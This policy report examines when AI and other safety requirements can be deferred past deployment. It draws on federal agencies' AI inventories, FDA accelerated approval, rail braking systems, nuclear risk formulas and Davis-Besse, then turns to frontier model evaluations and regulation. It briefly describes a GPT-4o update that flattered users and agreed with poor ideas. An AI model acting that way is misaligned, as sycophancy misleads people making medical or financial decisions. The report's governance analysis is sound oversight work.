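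An agency must test such a system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and make sure humans can intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision should be able to get a human review and appeal, where appropriate, and users and the public should be able to send feedback.

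Under the memo, an agency had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that did not comply, with no remediation plan for agencies that were late. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a particular system, after a written finding that meeting it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify it every year, but can renew it indefinitely because it has no end date.

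The year was technically a phase-in, not a deferral, but it is still a good test of whether promised dates are met, because systems already making decisions about people kept running while their agencies worked to meet the requirements.

It was also the second attempt, after a 2024 Biden administration memo that required similar practices by 1 December of that year. By mid-December, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies had listed 227 uses that affected rights or safety, and 206 had received extensions of up to a year. An extension might cover only one practice, so a use that received one may have met the other requirements. *AI in Action*, another federal page, reports that by the same date agencies had finished impact assessments for more than 80% of these uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Independent evaluation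 was among the practices for which agencies most often wanted more time, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*. M-25-21 then replaced the earlier memo, giving agencies whose extensions ran to December 2025 another four months without a new request.

Federal agencies published most of their 2025 AI inventories in January 2026. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that the inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. One of these was Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to identify people from photographs. FedScoop reported in January that officers were already using it in the field, although the impact assessment was unfinished and the agency had yet to identify the app's potential impacts.

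AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of OMB's data, gives a rough idea of which safeguards lagged. Of the 127 high-impact uses with an answer about pre-deployment testing, 45 had completed it and 82 had it in progress. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required an answer only for fully deployed uses, so many of those 82 systems were probably in service before their testing was finished. Appeals were further behind, with agencies reporting an established process for 16 uses and one still in progress for 78. More than 300 uses had no answer to either question, but agencies didn't have to answer for uses still in development or on trial, so the missing answers can't be counted as failures.

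### What happened on 3 April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters contacted 28 agencies and compared their inventories before and after the deadline. The results varied widely:

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance for its one high-impact use, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
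| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine safeguard entries for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
| NASA | One high-impact use, with monitoring unfinished and the independent review incomplete |
| State | Two uses with no information on appeals, and a third retired |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed use short of the requirements, and a records system relabelled as not high-impact |
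| Energy | Two deployed uses relabelled as not high-impact, and a waiver for another tool |
| General Services Administration | No use ended, and no risk levels in its inventory |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | No high-impact uses identified |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

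The deadline had some effect. Veterans Affairs, which has far more high-impact uses than any other agency, completed its entries and took some systems out of service. Labor said it had stopped using anything that failed. Agencies might have done less if the memo had let them file a plan and keep using the systems. But neither a completed entry nor a blank one proves whether a safeguard is in place. NASA's spokesperson said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but the agency's inventory listed two of them as unfinished.

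The deadline had the least effect at the agencies with the most at stake. The Justice and Homeland Security departments, which use AI to investigate and identify people, had published no update. Homeland Security had been through a long partial government shutdown, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this didn't excuse missing a deadline everyone had known about. The memo relies on each agency to switch off its own systems, so an agency that reports nothing can keep using them.

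Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had filled in most of the safeguard entries for its high-impact uses. It had also moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to pilot status, although immigration officers had been using it since September 2025. The tool's safeguard entries, all previously marked "in progress", disappeared. The department retired other systems, including one that had scored how likely noncitizens were to abscond since 2019. It is unclear whether the deadline prompted this. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, asked what had happened between April and July to the systems with no recorded safeguards. The department had not replied to FedScoop's questions when the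 article appeared.

Relabelling makes the results harder to interpret. If an agency has ten high-impact uses, brings six into compliance and relabels the other four, it can report full compliance while those four run as before. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted 110 uses that agencies had first presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Some of these decisions may well be right. The two uses that the Energy Department relabelled are versions of Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, and an appeals process makes little sense for a tool that drafts emails. Other decisions are more doubtful. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's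 reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

The category may shrink further. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel agency has since suggested that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside it. There is also some pressure in the other direction. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses, and in September its inspector general said it needed to classify them better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

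Agencies hardly used waivers. The one that FedScoop described oddly covers a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department had not labelled high-impact. Agencies may have met the requirements and so not needed waivers, but it is at least as likely that they found it easier to relabel a system, return it to pilot status or say nothing than to publish a written justification. Waivers may become more common. In October, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that a new directive lets the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Critics pointed out that such a waiver has no expiry date and needs no independent review.

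The Los Alamos waiver removed the independent review, which fits a pattern. An approver could learn from independent review whether the other safeguards work, but it is often among the last checks to be done. NASA had not completed its independent review either, independent evaluation was a frequent subject of extension requests in 2024, and independent assessment was a problem in the Veterans Affairs audit. This doesn't prove that organisations avoid outside scrutiny on purpose, since reviewers are scarce and can't finish until the developers have.

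### Medicines on sale before the final trial

In these government cases, it is hard to say what harm, if any, the delay caused. Harm from delay is easier to see in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious condition based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The FDA in effect defers the most important test until after release, because the company may sell the drug while it runs a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

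There are good reasons to approve some drugs before a trial confirms that they work. A dying patient can't wait six years for the trial, and many drugs approved early are later shown to work. But until the trial ends, some patients take a drug that doesn't work and are exposed to its side effects.

Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, is a notorious but atypical example. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011. Results from the confirmatory trial came out in 2019 and showed no benefit. FDA staff proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the company contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023, twelve years after its approval and more than three years after the trial failed. The early approval also made the trial harder to run. Few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo when their doctors could already prescribe the drug, so the researchers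 recruited most of the participants abroad.

This suggests that a remediation plan for an AI evaluation could easily leave out two problems. Releasing the product can make the deferred test slower or harder to carry out, and a bad result doesn't automatically take the product off the market.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and gave it a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug. Requiring the trial to have started, but not finished, before the drug is sold is a compromise between a gate and a deferral. It deals well with the risk that a company never starts the trial, but patients may still take an ineffective drug while the trial runs, even if it finishes on time.

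### Trains that could not brake themselves

In 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress responded by requiring railways to install *positive train control* by the end of 2015. The system brakes a train automatically if it is going too fast or is about to pass a stop signal. The railways had to equip tens of thousands of miles of track and thousands of locomotives, and most were far behind as the deadline approached. Some warned they would have to stop running trains. Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. They finished at the end of 2020, five years after the original deadline.

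On 18 December 2017, an Amtrak train derailed near DuPont, Washington, after entering a curve with a 30 mph limit at nearly 80 mph. Three passengers died. The automatic braking system was not yet working on that line, and federal investigators concluded that it would have prevented the crash.

Seven weeks later, near Cayce, South Carolina, a passenger train ran through a wrongly set switch and hit a parked freight train, killing two of the passenger train's crew. Workers had turned off the signals in the area to install the new braking system, and staff were directing trains by radio until the work was finished. The repair work had temporarily made the line more dangerous, and the interim measure failed to prevent the crash.

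For railways that were already running, the deferral was probably the lesser evil. Most could not have had the system ready in 2015 whatever Congress did, so enforcing the deadline would have meant stopping many of the trains. Passengers would then have travelled by road, which kills far more people per mile, and freight, including dangerous chemicals, would have moved to lorries or not moved at all. It would therefore be too simple to attribute all five deaths to the extension.

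That defence doesn't apply to the DuPont crash. The train was the first to carry paying passengers on a newly rebuilt route. Until that morning, trains had used an older, slower line along the coast, and they could have kept using it for a few more months. After the crash, passenger trains went back to the coastal line, and the state's transport department decided to keep them there until the braking system was working on the new route.

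## Testing whether a requirement can wait

The extended deadline for train braking systems was easier to defend for railways that were already running than for the new route at DuPont. The requirement was the same in both cases but the circumstances differed, so an approver needs questions to ask about each gap as well as a list of deferrable requirements.

Each of the five questions in this table reflects an existing rule, but the set is this report's own, and no regulator uses it as a whole.

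| Question | Answer that points to a gate | Existing rule that reflects it |
|---|---|---|
| Can people undo harm done in the interval? | No | CMMC does not let contractors defer gaps that could lead to theft of the data |
| Is the missing measure the one that would reveal the harm? | Yes | CMMC Level 3 does not let contractors defer their security operations centre |
| Do other measures, or the remediation plan itself, depend on it? | Yes | CMMC assessors cannot finish an assessment without a system security plan |
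| Can the operator limit exposure until the fix? | No | Aircraft equipment lists attach conditions to flying with a broken item |
| Can someone other than the beneficiary confirm the fix? | No | Government assessors carry out the closeout check at CMMC Level 3 |

Undoing harm requires restoring what people lost as well as stopping the cause. A developer can cut off a user who has obtained instructions for a nerve agent, but the user keeps the instructions. Even the tax office's nine missing security keys are less clearly safe to defer than they first seemed, because the company can restore records an intruder altered but can't recall tax returns an intruder copied. The deferral is acceptable mainly because the company limits exposure by blocking outside logins to the nine accounts.

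The question about revealing harm separates requirements that prevent harm from requirements that detect it. If a preventive safeguard is missing but monitoring works, the organization learns of the harm and can respond. If monitoring is missing, the organization gets no alert and may take the absence of reported harm as a sign that the deferral is going well.

Dependence is harder to spot, as with the probe heater and the take-off alarm on the Spanair aircraft. A remediation plan can also depend on the measure it postpones. If a developer promises to add whatever safeguards an unfinished evaluation shows are needed, nobody can say what the plan will cost, how long it will take or whether it is possible.

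An interim measure limits exposure only if it addresses the same harm as the missing safeguard and works without that safeguard. Restricting a model to fifty known customers reduces the number of people who might misuse it, but does little to stop a thief from copying its weights.

The beneficiary in the last question is anyone who gains from keeping the system on. That often includes the buyer as well as the vendor, since a government office that relies on a tool may be as reluctant as the vendor to report that a fix failed.

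If people can't undo the harm and the operator can't limit exposure to it, the requirement is a gate, whatever the answers to the other questions. A measure that would reveal the harm, or that other measures depend on, is also a gate unless a substitute can do the same job in the meantime. For example, staff could read logs by hand while engineers repair an automatic monitor. If nobody independent can confirm the fix, the approver should find someone who can before granting the deferral, because otherwise there is no independent way to tell whether the deadline was met. Other requirements may wait under a remediation plan with an interim measure.

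The approver has to repeat the test for each step, because a gap that is tolerable in a limited release may be intolerable when the developer publishes the weights.

### Putting a number on the wait

These questions sort requirements, but they don't show how long a wait is too long. Nuclear regulators have a method for that. A reactor has duplicate safety equipment, and its licence lets the owner keep running it for a set number of days while, say, one emergency pump is under repair. Owners sometimes ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for more days. NRC's *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) gives a formula for judging such requests, which in simplified form is:

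added risk = (accident rate with the equipment out − normal accident rate) × duration

Suppose the normal rate of reactor core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year and the rate with the pump out of service is 6 in 100,000. The difference is 5 in 100,000 a year, so the added risk over seven days is 5/100,000 × 7/365, or about 1 in a million. Over 30 days it is about 4 in a million.

NRC treats an added risk below 1 in a million as small, so the owner in this example could have seven days but not 30. For a one-time extension, NRC accepts up to 10 in a million, or 73 days in this example, if the owner takes effective measures to reduce the risk in the meantime. These limits date from 2011, and anyone applying the method to a real plant should use NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021).

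Several details of the 2011 guide match the five questions. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter than those for core damage, which makes sense because nobody can put the material back. The owner must also identify other equipment that should not be out of service at the same time. NRC counts an interim measure only if the owner is not already taking credit for it. Applied to AI, that condition would catch a common weakness in remediation plans, where a developer offers abuse monitoring as compensation for a missing filter even though it already counts that monitoring as one of its protections.

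The formula also shows how much risk a late fix adds. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, two high-risk flaws that policy allowed 60 days to fix stayed open for 17 to 21 months. If the accident rate is constant, a 60-day deferral that lasts that long carries about nine to eleven times the planned risk. In the pump example, 60 days would add a risk of about 8 in a million, which is within the limit for a one-time extension with interim measures. Seventeen months would add about 71 in a million and 21 months about 88 in a million, both far beyond any limit in the guide. An approver should therefore base the calculation on how long similar repairs have actually taken rather than on the date in the plan.

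Even this may be too optimistic, because the rate can rise during the wait, for example if attackers learn of an open flaw or a crack grows. If the added rate starts at zero and rises steadily, the risk grows with the square of the duration, so a deferral that lasts ten times as long as planned carries a hundred times the risk.

### The postponed inspection at Davis-Besse

The accident rate without the measure is often the hardest number to find. In 2001, the NRC had to estimate such a rate for Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio.

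A steel cap about six inches thick, called the vessel head, closes the top of the reactor at Davis-Besse, and vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it. Inspectors had found cracked nozzles at another plant, and a nozzle that broke off would let cooling water escape from the reactor. In August 2001, the NRC asked the owners of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required shutting down the reactor, so FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down anyway to refuel. It told the NRC that an earlier shutdown could be costly and might cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* (2002).

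NRC had good reason to suspect a problem. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) found that all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and that FirstEnergy had not recently looked at all of its own nozzles. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. At the end of November, NRC told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could offer anything to make it unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler (598 °F instead of 605 °F) and name an operator who would start emergency cooling after an accident. NRC accepted the offer within days.

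The plant ran without incident until February. On 7 March 2002, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had given way, the plant would have depended on its backup systems to prevent a meltdown. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

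Before accepting the delay, NRC estimated the added risk. It put the chance that a nozzle would fail at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that such a failure would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying these gives 54 in a million a year, or about 7 in a million over the seven weeks. NRC rounded this down to 5 in a million.

The consultants who reviewed the estimate for GAO found that the figure of 1 in 50 had little behind it. FirstEnergy had estimated about 1 in 390. NRC staff gave the company no credit for its earlier inspections, which raised the figure to about 1 in 29, and then lowered it to 1 in 50 with only a brief explanation. The choice matters a great deal:

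| Assumed chance of nozzle failure per year | Source of the figure | Added chance of core damage over seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | FirstEnergy | 0.9 in a million |
| 1 in 50 | NRC, after adjustment | 7 in a million |
| 1 in 29 | NRC, before adjustment | 12 in a million |

Under the limits in the 2011 guide, NRC could approve the delay based on the first of these three figures, approve it only with effective interim measures based on the second, and refuse it based on the third. All three figures exceed the limit of 0.5 in a million that GAO found in NRC's guidance from the time.

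The agencies also disagreed about which risk figure to judge. GAO compared the yearly figure of 5.4 in 100,000 with NRC's yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 and concluded that the risk was too high. NRC (2004) objected that this figure was only an intermediate step in the calculation, because nobody had proposed to run the plant for a year without an inspection. NRC was right to account for the duration, but its own result of 5 in a million was still ten times the limit for a temporary change. NRC officials told GAO that they had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

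### What the calculation left out

None of the three estimates included corrosion, which GAO's consultants called the most serious shortcoming of the analysis. NRC staff believed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave a dry, harmless powder, although French plants had found corrosion from leaks during the 1990s and an American industry institute had published tests in 1998 showing that boric acid could corrode hot steel quickly. At Davis-Besse, an engineer had shown an NRC inspector a photograph of rust-coloured streaks on the vessel head, but the inspector did not recognise their importance and told nobody else at NRC.

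NRC answered that any risk assessment assumes the plant's owner has provided complete and accurate information, and that its staff had understood FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head during earlier shutdowns. The complaint about FirstEnergy is fair, but it also shows the danger of relying on the applicant's account of a part that nobody else has examined.

NRC had relied on detection before. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure, recounts that in 1993 the industry judged severe corrosion of this kind unlikely because someone would notice the leaks first, and NRC agreed. That judgement depended on someone being able to see the head properly. FirstEnergy had repeatedly put off a modification that would have made the area easier to reach, though every other owner of a plant of this design had made it. According to NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor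 Vessel Head Degradation*, the company cancelled the modification in 1992, funded it in 1998, scheduled it for 2002 and then moved it to 2004, partly to save money.

Postponing an inspection, unlike postponing a repair, therefore delays the information needed to decide whether waiting is safe. To calculate the risk, NRC needed the accident rate for a reactor with a damaged head, but it could learn the extent of the damage only from the inspection it was considering postponing. NRC later wrote that it would have required a shutdown if it had known about the damage.

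NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000 for the year before the discovery, more than a hundred times the yearly figure from 2001. Only four events at American plants since 1979 had scored higher, according to a September press notice from NRC (2004). The missed corrosion explains only part of the difference, because the 2005 analysis also included two faults that workers found months after the shutdown: debris could have blocked the water supply to the emergency pumps, and it could have damaged some of the pumps. The damage to the head alone added a chance of more than 1 in 10,000, at least about twice the 2001 figure. The combined risk was much higher because the plant would have needed the faulty systems to respond to a leak from the head.

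### The dispute over the decision

NRC's inspector general investigated the decision and reported in December 2002 that staff had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The report also found that NRC seemed to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would shut down a plant. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected both findings on behalf of the commission. He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that running the plant for a few more weeks raised no significant safety concern, and that the nozzle cracks they later found were within the range they had predicted. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to blame them for corrosion they had not known about.

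GAO could neither confirm nor refute the claim about money because NRC had not kept records of key meetings and did not explain its decision in writing for a year. GAO did conclude that the decision process lacked credibility. It also described a catch-22 in which NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting down the plant.

Meserve's defence is partly right. Staff correctly predicted the nozzle cracks, and the delay may have done little damage. FirstEnergy's original investigation concluded that the nozzle had probably been leaking for six to eight years, and NRC pointed out that a December shutdown would have revealed the same corrosion. On this account, the reactor ran for seven more weeks on a thin lining because of the deferral, and the lining held. In 2007, however, NRC learned of an analysis concluding that the cavity could have formed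 in as little as a few weeks. That would make the delay far more damaging, but the analysis deserves some caution because FirstEnergy commissioned it for an insurance dispute.

But the decision was poor even if the delay did little harm, because NRC didn't know the condition of the head and had strong reasons to suspect a leak. The inspection would reveal the harm, and nothing replaced it in the meantime. The interim measures were weak too. One NRC official called them "window dressing", since a slightly cooler reactor would hardly slow the cracks in seven weeks. NRC staff thought a dedicated operator would help, but learned after approving the delay that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone with other duties. Meserve said NRC quickly resolved this misunderstanding and that it did not affect the risk estimate.

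A gate would have avoided the catch-22 by shifting the burden of proof to FirstEnergy, which would have had to show by 31 December that the head was sound. It could not have done so without an inspection. When only the missing test can supply the evidence, whoever wants to postpone the test should bear the burden of proof.

### Deciding without reliable rates

One objection to using this method for AI is that nobody knows the accident rates. NRC had decades of experience with reactors, and the estimates for one type of nozzle failure still differed by a factor of 13. Nobody can say to within a factor of ten how likely a particular developer is to lose its model weights next year, or how often a missing filter will help someone build a weapon. If an approver puts a guess into the formula, the result will look more reliable than it is. At Davis-Besse, NRC believed its results were accurate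 to within a factor of two or three but gave GAO's consultants no basis for this.

The objection is right about the formula's output, so an approver should not accept or refuse an AI deferral based on a calculated probability. But the formula has two other uses that don't require a reliable rate.

The first is comparing schedules. A 90-day deferral carries three times the risk of a 30-day one, whatever the rate is, as long as it stays constant. NRC similarly says its own calculations are relatively insensitive to uncertainty, because a longer outage exposes the plant to more of the same kinds of failure. The comparison no longer holds if a new kind of failure appears during the wait, as corrosion did at Davis-Besse. For an AI system, this could happen if the developer gives the model new tools or connects it to new data during the deferral. The approver should then decide again instead of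 letting the old deferral continue.

The approver can also use the formula in reverse, starting with the largest acceptable risk and calculating the highest rate that would stay within it. Suppose a developer wants 60 days to finish a protection for its weights, and the approver would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the gap leads to a theft. The added theft rate would then have to be below about 6 in 10,000 a year.

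The approver can now ask what evidence supports such a low rate. As a rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* years of observation, one can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 3/*n* a year. To support the rate in this example, the developer would need about 4,900 years without a theft, added up across comparable systems with the same gap. No developer has anything close to this, so two years without a theft is almost no evidence that the rate is low enough. The developer would need a different kind of argument, for instance that the only copy is on machines with no outside connection.

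The same calculation gives a much easier standard for a milder harm. If the worst result is that a public information service goes offline for a day, the approver might accept a 1 in 10 chance of it over 60 days. Five years without such a failure would be enough. Not knowing the failure rate is therefore no reason to make every requirement a gate. It matters most where the harm is severe and permanent, and in those cases the question about undoing harm already calls for a gate.

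### The cost of waiting and the rival's model

Another objection is that the method counts the risk of going ahead but not the harm from waiting. This would be a serious fault, but it is easy to correct. The NRC recognises that shutting down a reactor has risks too, and suggests that owners compare them with the risk of continuing to run when a calculation is marginal. For an AI system, the risk of going ahead should be compared with the risk of whatever people would use in the meantime, which might be an older program, an overworked clerk or nothing.

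Suppose a health service has an AI tool for reading scans that would save two lives a month, but one safeguard needs another month of work. If using the tool without the safeguard for that month carries a 1 in 50 chance of a fault that kills 20 patients, the expected loss is 0.4 lives, and the health service should probably go ahead. If the same fault could kill 2,000, the expected loss is 40 lives, and it should wait. If the chance of the fault is unknown, the health service can again calculate how low it would have to be to justify going ahead. With 2,000 lives at risk, it would have to be below 1 in 1,000 for the month.

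This comparison should count only the benefits lost during the wait. A month's delay usually loses about a month of benefits, though supporters of a system tend to cite everything it will ever achieve. An approver should ask for evidence of these losses, just as for the risks. FirstEnergy may have been right to warn of power shortages, but it would also have paid for the early shutdown.

The argument about rivals is harder to answer. If a careful developer waits, a less careful one may release a similar model first, and the public may be no safer. In the formula, the rival's release raises the "normal" rate, so the careful developer's own release adds less risk. This can be a good reason to go ahead when the rival's model is already available, is about as capable and lacks the same safeguard. The argument is much weaker when the rival's model is only a rumour. A developer with a two-month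 lead can spend five weeks on a missing safeguard and still release first.

The argument also applies to some risks more than others. If a rival's chatbot already gives the same dangerous answers, one more source adds little. But a rival's release doesn't make the theft of a developer's own unreleased weights any less dangerous, particularly if they belong to a more capable model. A single developer can argue that others won't wait, but a regulator with authority over all of them can impose the same gate on each, so that none falls behind by meeting it.

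## Capability evaluations before use and release

A regulator choosing one requirement for every developer to meet before using or releasing a model might well choose capability evaluations. A developer that doesn't know whether its model could break into a power company's network can't say how strong its filters should be or how closely to monitor its users.

In a typical evaluation, testers give the model tasks that resemble steps in a dangerous project, such as retrieving a protected file from a simulated network, and record how many it completes. They usually switch off the filters that ordinary users encounter, to find out what the model can do. The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its *safety framework*, a published policy on which risks to test for and which protections to require.

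The answers to most of the five questions support making these evaluations a gate. Other protections depend on the results, nobody can take back real help with a biological weapon, and without the test, the first sign that a model can give such help may be its misuse. Only the question about limiting exposure leaves some room for delay. A developer that hasn't finished an evaluation can assume the worst result and apply the protections that a failed test would require. This is an adequate substitute if those protections exist and work, but not if the developer wants to publish the weights.

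### Which parts can wait

An evaluation consists of several pieces of work, and they don't all have to happen at the same time.

| Part | Before use inside the company | Before general release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | A first round, in isolation | The full set, on the version going out | Nothing that bears on severe, permanent harm |
| Decision that the risk is acceptable | Yes | Yes, made again | Never |
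| Outside testing | If the first round shows a serious ability | For the most severe risks | For lesser risks |
| Written report | Results and reasons, for whoever decides | The same, brought up to date | The edited public version |
| Repeat tests | Not applicable | A schedule, and a list of events that trigger one | The tests themselves |

The first round of capability evaluations has to come before internal use, because a model can do damage when engineers let it work on the company's code, which they may do for hours unsupervised. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

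In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in the company's own framework, which it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also paused some training runs over cybersecurity concerns, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. If OpenAI had waited until launch week to test, it would have learned of the problem after months of training and internal use.

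A gate on internal use has to let testers run the model, but only in an isolated environment, away from the company's own systems, until the first results are in. The developer then has to test again before release, because further training can add abilities that an early version lacked.

Once the evaluation results are available, deciding whether the risk is acceptable may take only an afternoon, so there is no practical reason to defer the decision. If nobody makes it, the model is released by default. The decision also needs to be assigned to a named person with the authority to refuse release.

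It is harder to decide whether outside testing can be deferred. It allows someone who doesn't benefit from a result to confirm it, but there are few qualified testers, and developers typically give them limited access, technical information and time. Requiring outside tests for every risk before every release would create a long queue. It is more sensible to require them first for weapons and serious cyberattacks, and for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish. For lesser risks, outsiders can test the model during a limited release, while the developer can still cut off access.

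The report is the easiest part to defer, provided the approver has the results and reasoning before deciding. Releasing the public version two weeks late does little harm in itself, but late documents need a deadline, like everything else in a remediation plan.

Repeat tests can only happen after release, but the developer can decide before release when to run them and which events, such as connecting the model to new tools, will bring the date forward. These tests matter because a model's abilities depend on what people connect to it and how much they spend running it. An attack that is too expensive to attempt in March may be affordable by December.

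Some behaviour problems are less severe than help with weapons, but developers should still test for them before general release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with poor ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but that could not undo any bad medical or financial decisions users had already made with the model's encouragement. Testing for sycophancy could reasonably continue during a release to a small share of users, but should finish before everyone gets the update.

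### What the rules make a precondition

Laws on AI testing can require a developer to run tests, to publish something about them, or to withhold a model that does badly. People often confuse these duties, but only the last can block the release of a dangerous model. A developer can meet the first two and still release a model the same day it publishes alarming results.

Europe comes closest to imposing a duty not to release. The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, and developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2 of the code as requiring signatories to base "go/no-go decisions" about development, release and use on whether they judge the systemic risks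 acceptable. This covers internal steps as well as release, so a signatory that defers the assessment cannot make these decisions properly.

The chapter also treats evaluations as something to do throughout a model's life. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories will often need methods at least as good as the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This exception is sensible because, for example, a small model that fails every easy question about virology doesn't need a six-week laboratory study.

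Writing up the assessment is a separate duty from carrying it out. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code. This policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), has a separate part on the model report that covers its contents and later updates. If a regulator wants to allow some delay, it should allow it for the write-up.

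The code has two weaknesses as a check before release. The developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it doesn't have to sign the code, since it may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission also couldn't enforce the rules for their first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls started only a year later.

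California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on publication. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that also covers use of its models inside the company. By the time it releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of any outside evaluators. The law does not make release conditional on a good result in that assessment.

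SB 53 can still stop a release indirectly. If a developer promises in its framework to hold back any model above a certain threshold, releasing one would break the promise, and the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million. The law is therefore only as strict as the framework the developer wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation.

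The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's approach. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a published framework and incident reports but has no such ban. The ban's vagueness was a reason to drop it, since "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little idea of what it must prove, but legislators could have kept the ban and defined the standard more precisely.

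The American federal arrangement is the hardest to classify. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The White House completed the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. The legal site Just Security noted that the order creates no mandatory licence, and argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute.

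The administration soon went beyond the order's text. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the Mythos 5 model. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed to pressure from the administration.

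The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, and objects that the administration declined to make it public. This secrecy is the framework's main flaw as a pre-release check. Developers can't prepare for a test without knowing the pass mark, and the public can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because officials gave way. But the government showed that it could keep a frontier model off the market for almost three weeks, which a duty to publish could not do.

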